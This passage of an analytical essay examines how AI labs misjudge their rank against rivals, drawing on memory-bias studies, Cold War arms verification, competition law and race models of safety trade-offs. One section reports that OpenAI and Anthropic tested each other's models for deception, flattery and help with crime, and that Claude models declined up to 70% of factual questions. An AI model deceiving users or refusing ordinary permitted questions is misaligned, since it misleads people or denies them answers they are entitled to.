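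The best performers remembered their ranks accurately, and errors became more common further down the ranking. To test whether weaker managers simply had worse memories, Huffman and colleagues controlled for their results in other quarters. Managers who did worse in the second quarter still tended to remember it less accurately. Those who had done worse generally remembered doing worse, but they remembered a better rank than they had actually received.

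Managers who remembered their earlier rank as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking, though this figure is imprecise because the sample was small. Their predictions also followed the rank they remembered more closely than the one they had achieved. This doesn't prove that misremembering caused the overconfidence, because wanting to think well of themselves could have distorted both their memories and their predictions.

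Investors make similar errors. According to *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors remembered higher returns on their most important recent trades than they had earned. Those with larger memory errors were more overconfident and traded more often.

Moore and Healy attribute their students' persistent errors about rank to poor information about other people. That explanation is less convincing for the store managers, who had a full table of everyone's results every quarter. Memory explains their errors better, at least in part.

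The store managers also had little reason to correct themselves, and a mistaken belief can last a long time when it doesn't reduce a manager's bonus. Over the following two quarters, the overconfident managers ranked no worse overall than the others. They seemed to earn higher profits but get lower customer service scores, and they hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

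Nail salons are a poor guide to whether AI labs would notice a published ranking. The salons in Kim's experiment had about four employees present on average, while a large lab can pay people to follow every new test. Kim leaves open whether the results apply to larger firms, which have more resources but also more to track. Kim also cites research on large textile manufacturers that didn't know about practices as common as keeping the factory floor uncluttered, so size alone doesn't guarantee attention.

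A lab's information about its rivals also goes out of date much faster than a nail salon's. Last year's manicure price may still be roughly right, but a ranking of AI models can be wrong within weeks. Managers who know the latest public scores could still rely on a six-month-old impression of a rival's chips, staff or training methods, because there is no leaderboard for these that would prompt them to check.

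The store managers are a closer match, because they competed repeatedly for rank and had money at stake. But they were judging themselves against more than 200 colleagues, while a lab's leaders judge a whole company against a few rivals. The store managers remembered a bonus score they shared with nearby stores more accurately than their own rank, and with less bias in their own favor. Lab leaders might therefore be more honest about their company's rank than about their own performance, though that might not hold for a founder who sees the company as a personal achievement.

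The managers also had to answer from memory. A lab can look up its past rankings on an index, so faulty memory should distort its view of them less. Memory could distort the lab's view of its own forecasting more, because an internal prediction that "we'll be first by June" may never be written down, and people who forget how confident they were can't learn from having been wrong.

These studies therefore give us good reason to expect that accurate rankings alone won't correct a lab's overplacement, but we can't use them to estimate how large the remaining error would be.

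### Making a ranking harder to forget

A lab can start by asking each manager to guess the company's rank and its gap to each main rival, and to write the guesses down before seeing the latest results from an outside tester such as CAISI. Kim tested part of this idea and found that trying to answer made salon owners more interested in competitor information. The exercise might also make lab managers' beliefs more accurate, but that is an inference.

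The report should probably be short and name the rivals, as Kim's postcard did. Kim compared the postcard only with no postcard, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer report or an anonymous average would have had the same effect.

Announcing the next forecast in advance has better support. Zimmermann tested this directly, although with students who had money at stake. A lab could end each report with the date of the next forecast and the name of the person who will score it. The lab would probably also need to reward accuracy, because the effect of an announcement without a reward is untested.

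Repetition alone is not enough, since the store managers saw their ranks every quarter for years. Timing may matter more. Bad news lost most of its effect on the students within a month, so it makes sense to show managers their last ranking just before they make a new forecast, but none of these experiments tested such a reminder.

A written record of past predictions is also untested here, though it directly addresses the memory problem. The store chain had perfect records, but the managers made their predictions without them. A lab should therefore show the record to the forecaster. It might read, "In March you gave us a 70% chance of being first in June. We were third." The record should include the original probability because Zimmermann suggests that people may also forget how confident they were before bad news arrived.

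Managers who remember a bad result may still explain it away, as people often did with imagined failures in the premortem experiments. A lab, for example, can plausibly blame the choice of test. Before the results arrive, managers could write down which test they consider fair and what result would change their minds. They could also ask someone whose reputation doesn't depend on the model to interpret the result. This suggestion is consistent with Möbius's finding that people update better when their egos aren't involved, but it is also an inference.

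Finally, managers need to know which decisions the ranking should inform. The salon owners in Kim's study could respond by changing one price, but a lab that learns it ranks third has no such obvious response. If nobody has decided which plans depend on the ranking, managers can accept it and change nothing, much as the planners at Central Command did with their red team's doubts.

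## Exchange of information between rivals

Even a lab that has studied every published ranking may not know what its rival has built since the last release. The rival knows, so the simplest correction would be to ask, but James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why the lab would usually learn little from the answer.

### Why a claim alone should change little

In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. They can fight for the whole sum instead, at a cost of $20 to each side. If both are certain of winning, both expect $80 from fighting, and no division gives each of them that much. If one state puts its chance of winning at p and the other puts its own at r, a division that suits both exists only when:

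(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, or p + r ≤ 1.4

Two states can still settle if each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but not if each thinks its chance is 80%. An exchange of information therefore only has to bring the two estimates close enough for a settlement, even if they still disagree.

Since fighting is wasteful, both states would gain from comparing what they know. But each also wants the larger share of what is in dispute. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that an enemy can't prepare. If an opponent would demand less after hearing "we are strong", every state would say it, including the weak ones, and the opponent would learn nothing from the claim.

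Suppose an AI lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's unreleased model is better than its own, and the rival then announces that it is. If companies make such announcements as often when they are behind as when they are ahead, then by Bayes' rule the lab's estimate should stay at 50%. If the rival's model instead passed an agreed test that weaker models pass only a ninth as often as better ones, the estimate should rise to 90%.

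The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan shows why a state may be unable to correct its rival's estimate even when it wants to. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own little-tested army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan attacked and won, which is strong evidence against Russia's near-certainty, though it doesn't prove that the Japanese estimate was right.

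AI labs have the same problem. If a lab backs up a boast about its next model by explaining the training method that made it better, the rival can copy the method.

Fearon's other explanation for war is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even when they agree about their relative strength. Exchanging data about strength doesn't solve that problem. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and argues that the lack of trust adds more to the danger.

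### The missile gap

On February 5, 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By Fearon's reasoning, American analysts should have paid little attention to the announcement. But a paper by CIA analysts that June accepted mass production as a fact, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history edited by Bird and Bird. In reality, the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

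The boast was plausible, because the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched the first satellite in 1957. It was also useful to some Americans, including opponents of the Eisenhower administration and those who wanted a bigger military budget. Fearon's model assumes that the listener wants to know the truth, but some listeners don't.

In August 1960, US intelligence agencies made three competing forecasts of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They admitted they had too little direct evidence to know the scale of the program, and they couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site away from the test range. Army intelligence argued that this failure was evidence of a small force. It reasoned much better than Team B, which later treated missing evidence as a bad sign.

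The same month, an American Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. By September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares the forecasts for mid-1963.

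| Who made the forecast | Launchers forecast in August 1960 | Launchers forecast in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 200 | 75–125 |
| Director of Central Intelligence | 400 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 700 | 250 |

A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number of operational launchers on October 1, 1963, at 105 to 120. The joint forecast was about right, and the Air Force's was more than twice the later estimate.

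The 1961 US estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers are unusually good evidence that beliefs changed. In June the official estimate of existing launchers was 50 to 100, and a memo released by the State Department shows that individual agencies' figures ran from "a few" to 125. In September the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 because analysts had new information, not because the Soviet Union had scrapped any missiles. Force levels alone would not have shown this change, since the United States went on to build more than a thousand ICBM launchers.

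The new information left analysts' estimate of Soviet medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, at 250 to 300 and made them surer of it, so it didn't simply make them less worried. It also corrected their belief that these missiles moved around in mobile units.

The satellite photographs were not solely responsible for the lower estimate. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force did not accept the new figure and still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961, though it had cut its forecast for 1963 by almost two-thirds. Before the photographs, each service's estimate had tended to support its case for a larger share of the defense budget.

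The missile gap was also the reverse of overplacement. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, although many Americans thought it was falling behind. The photographs corrected their estimate of Soviet strength.

### How an exchange works

The United States resolved the missile gap without Soviet consent. In an exchange, each side hands over its figures and lets the other check them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, had the main parts:

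1. **Agree on what to count.** The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and both countries had to destroy all of them.
2. **Declare.** Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), each gave the other data on its missiles, launchers and supporting equipment as of November 1, 1987. Using the same date for both sides prevents a misleading comparison between one side's current force and the other's old one.
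3. **Check.** From July 1, 1988, American teams had 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants to watch the gates around the clock.
4. **Argue about discrepancies.** Either side could take a complaint to a joint commission.
5. **Revise the estimate.** Each government's analysts compare the checked figures with their own and change their estimates if necessary.

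*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) reports that the American agency that ran the inspections expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in front of American inspectors.

That is strong evidence that force levels changed but much weaker evidence about beliefs, because analysts revise their estimates in secret and no treaty requires them to publish the results.

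Visits to declared sites also can't find what a country has left off its list. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned but the Soviet declaration hadn't included. Inspectors can check a declaration in detail, but a country still needs satellites and spies to find undeclared weapons.

The commission couldn't settle a serious dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration repeatedly raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty. The United States called a meeting of the commission in October 2016 and made public the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. The treaty's inspections had ended more than 15 years earlier. The United States withdrew from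 the treaty in 2019.

### From SALT II to the end of New START

An exchange of data doesn't by itself tell either side who is ahead. In 1979, when the two countries signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons, they agreed on these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
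| **Total** | **2,284** | **2,504** |

The Soviet Union had 220 more launchers and bombers in total, but the United States had almost four times as many heavy bombers. The United States also had 496 submarine launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's 128. Negotiators could accept every figure and still disagree about which side was stronger, and the same is true of comparisons of AI capability.

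American analysts probably learned little about Soviet numbers from the SALT II figures, because they could already count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. The START treaty of 1991 and the New START treaty of 2010 let inspectors check the number of warheads inside a missile, which satellites can't see. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads.

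Even a few surprise checks make cheating risky. Suppose a country misreports its weapons at 5 of 100 sites and the other side inspects 18 sites at random each year. The chance that it visits at least one of the five is about 64% in the first year and about 87% over two years.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its report on 2024, the US State Department could say only that Russia was probably close to the limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Analysts' central estimate had hardly changed, but they were less certain of it. This suggests that the exchange mainly let each side make precise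 estimates without being overconfident in them.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the legal duty of the United States and Russia to exchange data and accept inspections. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits on force levels for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have brought back the inspections. A separate 1988 agreement commits the two countries to notify each other of certain missile launches. It doesn't cover how many warheads they have, so each has to rely on its own satellites and spies for that information.

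### What companies may tell each other

A company that wants to measure itself against its rivals can join a benchmarking group. Members send figures such as their costs or staffing to an intermediary, which makes sure they have all counted the same way. The intermediary then pools the figures and tells each member how it compares, for example that its energy costs are in the highest quarter of the group.

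This arrangement weakens both of the motives Fearon describes. Members who exaggerate can't impress their rivals, who see only the pooled results, and they make their own comparison less accurate. Members can also report honestly without revealing their secrets to a named competitor. But the anonymity limits what they learn. Salon owners learned from Kim's postcards which neighbor charged what, whereas a member of a benchmarking group may learn that it is third of eight without learning who is ahead.

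In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (2018), Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl randomly assigned 2,820 young Chinese firms either to small groups whose managers met every month for a year or to no meetings. The meetings raised revenue by 8.1%, and the gains lasted for at least another year. Managers who were given useful business information shared it more readily with managers who weren't their competitors. The managers also found new suppliers and customers at the meetings, so learning from each other explains only part of the gain. The experiment did not test whether managers became better at judging their rank.

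Competition law restricts this kind of exchange because it can help companies keep prices high. Suppose a company that quietly cuts its price gains $1 million a month until its rivals notice, then loses $3 million in the price war that follows. If they take six months to notice, it comes out $3 million ahead. If a shared report would reveal the cut after one month, the company would lose $2 million, so it doesn't cut its price and customers pay more. This can happen without an agreement to fix prices. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had given each other their latest prices on request, although they had no agreement to stick to those prices.

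Companies that sold tractors in Britain ran an exchange that let each of them see its rivals' sales and market shares in detail. The European Commission banned the arrangement in 1992, and the European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998.

Using an intermediary doesn't always make an exchange legal. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and sold them detailed reports. The department alleged that the reports helped the processors raise prices. The same year, American regulators withdrew guidelines that many industries had used as a safe harbor. Under those guidelines, a third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total.

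To protect competition, regulators prefer that rivals exchange old, pooled and anonymous data. Those conditions would suit a group of hospitals comparing wages much better than a few leading AI labs, because a lab needs figures for particular rivals that are at most weeks old to judge its rank.

### What AI developers could disclose

Labs and governments could exchange several kinds of information about AI, and each reveals something different.

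| What a lab discloses | What it shows about standing | What it may give away | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | What the lab could train next | Its plans and its dependence on certain suppliers | Satellite photos, electricity use, chip sales |
| Scores on agreed tests | How capable one model is now | That a strong model is close to release | Watch someone run the tests |
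| Safety incidents | Very little | Weaknesses in security | Compare with reports from users and victims |
| Training methods | Why the lab is ahead | The lead itself | Try the methods |

Test scores look like the best compromise because they show how good a model is without revealing how the lab made it. Japan had no such option in 1904, when it could not show Russia its military strength without also revealing how it planned to fight.

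If rivals can check the scores, staying silent puts a lab at a disadvantage. Suppose rivals assume a lab's score could be anything from 0 to 100. A lab that scores above 50 will publish to show it is better than average. Rivals then assume a silent lab scored below 50, perhaps 25, so a lab that scored 40 also gains from publishing. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower scores until almost every lab publishes, a process economists call unraveling.

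In practice, rival labs stop short of full disclosure, partly because they can choose which tests to report. A strong lab may also keep quiet so that rivals don't speed up. A lab's silence could therefore mean that it has nothing good to report or that it is hiding good results.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) warn that cooperation between rival countries on AI safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are especially sensitive, because the questions themselves can contain secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think the most suitable subjects for cooperation include methods for verifying claims about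 AI. Research on these methods wouldn't itself be an exchange of capability data, but it could make a later exchange more believable.

### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

A developer can settle doubts about a model's capability by letting everyone download it. A lab can't pass off a weak model as strong this way, because rivals would run it and find out. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

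Williams (2025) writes in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American leadership in AI "collapsed" after DeepSeek's announcement. Shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell 17% on January 27. Because investors had money at stake, the drop is some of the best evidence that a disclosure by one competitor changed what people on the other side believed.

But the share price reflected more than beliefs about who was ahead. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million. Investors could reasonably have concluded that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips, whichever country was ahead. The reported cost left out earlier research and experiments. Rivals could test DeepSeek's claim about capability within hours by downloading the model, but they couldn't check the cost that way.

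The new belief wasn't necessarily more accurate than the old one. DeepSeek's R1 arrived about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Americans who had thought China was years behind had good reason to change their minds, but those who already thought the gap was a few months had learned little. Anyone who concluded that the American lead had disappeared had gone too far. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it eight months behind.

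A downloadable model shows the least that its developer can do, since the developer may have a better one it hasn't released. Releasing a model to inform a rival also lets the rival keep it. DeepSeek accepted that drawback to win users and a reputation. A lab that makes its money by selling access to its best model would be giving away its product if it did the same.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

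In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested how each other's models behaved, including whether they would deceive people, flatter them or help with a crime. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

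The exchange didn't establish which company had the more capable models. OpenAI wrote that the companies weren't attempting an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models much better. All the models tested were already public, and they didn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Anthropic therefore learned how OpenAI's older models behaved but didn't learn how capable its next one was.

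The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other special access and publish unflattering results. They could use the same arrangement for unreleased models and capability tests. That would be much more useful for judging rank, which is also why each company would be much less willing to do it. Competition lawyers would probably also object if the tests revealed what a rival was about to launch.

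### The talks between the United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

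The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

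The talks are about safety, and neither government has announced a commitment to tell the other how capable its models are, how much computing power it has or how far ahead it thinks it is. An incident channel might reveal some of this by accident, for example if one country reported that a model had done something the other thought impossible. But governments report incidents selectively, and a serious incident can result from poor security as easily as from a powerful model.

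Some proposed bargains between rivals also involve sharing something other than estimates of strength. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for leading are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The two sides would therefore need a reasonable estimate of the gap to tell whether the deal was worth attempting.

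Rival labs might be able to compare their models without revealing much else. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without either disclosing a fortune. Two labs could use a similar method to learn whose unreleased model scored higher, or whether the gap exceeded an agreed amount, while keeping the scores secret. The method can't stop a lab from entering a false score, so both sides would still have to agree on the test, watch each other run it and make sure that each was testing its best model.

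## Whether knowing the true gap makes a race safer

In some economists' and political scientists' models of technology races, disaster is more likely when the competitors know the true gap between them. This is a possible drawback of two labs comparing their unreleased AI systems, even if they would no longer be racing on an inflated idea of their lead.

### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Safety slows it down:

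performance = capability − safety

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck matters too:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

Here m is decisiveness, which determines how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by one unit, the most it can gain by giving up safety altogether, wins 73% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 5.

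The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety is the chance that it avoids a disaster, which would hurt both states equally. For each state, winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus "enmity". At an enmity of 0.9, losing to such a rival is worth 0.1, which is nearly as bad as a disaster.

Take two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.9, both at full safety. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.55. If decisiveness is 1 and one state cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to 52% and its payoff falls to 0.52. If decisiveness is 5, its chance rises to 62% and its payoff to 0.60, so the cut is worth making. But the other state has the same temptation, and once both have cut, neither is ahead. Solving the model for two equal states shows where they stop:

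safety = 2 / (decisiveness × enmity)

If the formula gives more than 1, they stay at full safety. At an enmity of 0.9, their safety is 0.44 when decisiveness is 5 and 0.22 when it is 10.

### What rivals do when they learn the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability (private information), both states' capabilities (public information), or neither. The last case might occur in a field so new that nobody can tell whether money and talent will help.

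Making private information public has opposite effects depending on the size of the gap it reveals. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, mainly because the leader can be careful without losing its lead, while those who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead.

When decisiveness is high, the harm from close races can outweigh the benefit. With private information, a strong state expects to win even if it takes safety precautions, so the dangerous races are mostly those between two weak states. With public information, any close race is dangerous, and close races are much more common than races between two weak states. If capabilities are spread evenly, two states have a 1% chance of both being in the bottom tenth of the range, but a 19% chance of being no more than a tenth of the range apart.

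As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close in capability soon have no reason to cut safety. States that can't see each other's capability also become more careful, but more slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, public information is riskier only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The threshold depends on the values they chose for enmity and the range of capabilities. At a decisiveness of 1, public information makes no difference because neither state ever gains by cutting safety.

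States that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A state can therefore make the race more dangerous by learning how capable it is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an earlier model with a more pessimistic result. It works much the same way, except that the best performer always wins, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

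| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". But public information can be safer than private when enmity is low, as the second row shows. Even when enmity is high, making information public may add little risk. With the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' graph, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% either way.

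### How decisive the AI race is

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, because developers know how to turn resources into results, and low when they are still looking for an approach that works.

Competitors can learn more about a technology during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take to build. It then greatly increased spending, and safety's share of the effort shrank.

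AI has features of both kinds of race. Developers know that more computing power usually helps, but new training methods have upset the rankings before. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that automating AI research will make progress faster and less predictable, so no country can be confident of winning. That unpredictability would keep decisiveness low. But automation might let a lab steadily extend a small lead, which would make the race highly decisive.

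A lab can also be wrong about how decisive a lead would be. If it believes a one-month lead will settle the race, it will cut safety to get that lead, even if it knows the gap exactly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the advantage a country gains by racing while its rival pauses as 0.15 divided by the level of technological uncertainty. A government that thinks the uncertainty is half what it really is will therefore think racing gives it twice the advantage it does. Forecasters could help by checking how often small leads in past technology races turned into lasting ones.

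### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when a country uses a risky technology before it has learned to make it safe. A follower holds back until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or isn't very capable. If it is very hostile and fairly close behind, it gambles on winning by cutting corners on safety, and the risk to both countries falls if it catches up. So a country a few months behind a bitter enemy could be more dangerous than one that is level or many years behind. Telling a government that it trails may calm or alarm it, depending on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing.

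In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

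Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent made one.

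The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In a simple analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. In the most detailed analysis, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but only when both players had just chosen safe development. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. If a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent hadn't, being further ahead was estimated to raise the odds of another unsafe choice. The effect of position is hard to separate from that of earlier behavior, because players got ahead by making unsafe choices.

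The players could see their true positions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they learn a lead was imaginary. Researchers could test that by hiding the positions, asking players to guess them, and then revealing them to some randomly chosen pairs.

### Races in which someone learned the truth

Learning that the Soviet Union was ahead in satellites made the United States hurry. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress in the 1950s, and President Eisenhower had given the speed of his own program a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the program urgent. An American satellite test failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

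The American atomic bomb project is an example of the opposite error. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known Germany would fail. But better information might not have made the project safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war.

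The missile gap also gives only limited support to the idea that knowing the true gap makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States did most of its building after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, going from about 40 intercontinental missiles that year to more than 1,000 by 1965. Contracts and budgets already in place may explain part of that increase, and the generals still wanted more missiles.

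Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it. But the cases do show that a government can learn the truth about a rival without changing its own plans.

### Correcting three mistaken beliefs

None of these race models includes an actor that overrates itself. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model may lack information, but they know what they lack and allow for it correctly. We therefore have to infer what correcting an inflated belief would do.

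The table does this with their equations, using a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.9. It assumes that only the lab is mistaken, and that its rival knows the true gap and thinks the lab does too. "Far" means a gap in capability of 0.9, and "slightly" means half that.

| What the lab believes | The truth | Lab's safety before correction | Lab's safety after | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
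|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is far ahead | It is level | 0.99 | 0.44 | 52% | 56% |
| It is level | It is far behind | 0.44 | 0.35 | 9% | 15% |
| It is slightly ahead | It is far ahead | 0.66 | 0.99 | 36% | 15% |

The percentages depend on invented values, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are of interest.

A lab that wrongly thinks it is far ahead is careful because it sees no need to hurry. When it learns that it is level with its rival, it cuts its safety by more than half. The chance of disaster rises only a little, because the careful lab had just a 6% chance of winning, so the risk already depended almost entirely on its rival's safety. The correction raises the lab's chance of winning to 50%, so it would want to know the truth even though the race becomes slightly more dangerous.

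In the second case, the lab learns that it will probably lose. Its own safety matters only if it wins, so it now has less reason to be careful. But this result is sensitive to decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 20, the same correction lowers the chance of disaster from 18% to 14%, because a lab that believes it is tied then cuts more corners than one that knows it is behind.

The third correction does the most good, and it is the only one of the three in which the lab had underrated its position. The lab learns that it has time to spare and uses it to work on safety. In this model, then, correction is safest when the leader is too worried, but most organizations' practices are meant to correct overconfidence.

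The effect also depends on which lab learns the true gap. Suppose both labs think they are level when one is far ahead. The chance of disaster is then 56%. It falls to 15% if both learn the truth, entirely because the leader becomes more careful, and to 9% if only the leader learns it. A published test result reaches both labs, whereas a premortem or a red team corrects only the lab that runs it.

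Economists have modeled overconfidence in simpler contests, where players choose how hard to compete but not how safely. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) found that when two otherwise identical players compete, more overconfidence in either one makes both try less hard, so removing it would intensify the contest. With more than two players, overconfidence can push effort above what rational players would choose, so removing it might reduce effort. A correction could therefore have opposite effects on a race between two governments and a race among five labs.

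In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (2024), the same economists found that a player with low or high confidence tries less hard than the rival, while one with intermediate confidence tries harder. So an exercise that lowers a lab's confidence from high to intermediate might make the lab work faster.

### The case for correcting the belief

The calculations above leave out the decision whether to race at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the two competitors as given and acknowledge that some states might do better to stay out. Camerer and Lovallo's experiment suggests that overplacement draws in competitors who wouldn't enter if they knew their rank. Extra competitors make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and capability from 0 to 1, Armstrong's formula for public information gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and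 83% with five. Persuading three hopeless entrants to stay out would lower the risk by far more than the few percentage points at stake in the first row of the table.

The calculations also assume that a lab or government that thinks it is ahead will relax. A false lead might instead embolden it to attack or refuse to negotiate. In Johnson's war game, the players who expected to rank highest were more likely to attack without provocation. If real leaders behave like those players, correcting their inflated judgments looks much more attractive than it does in the model.

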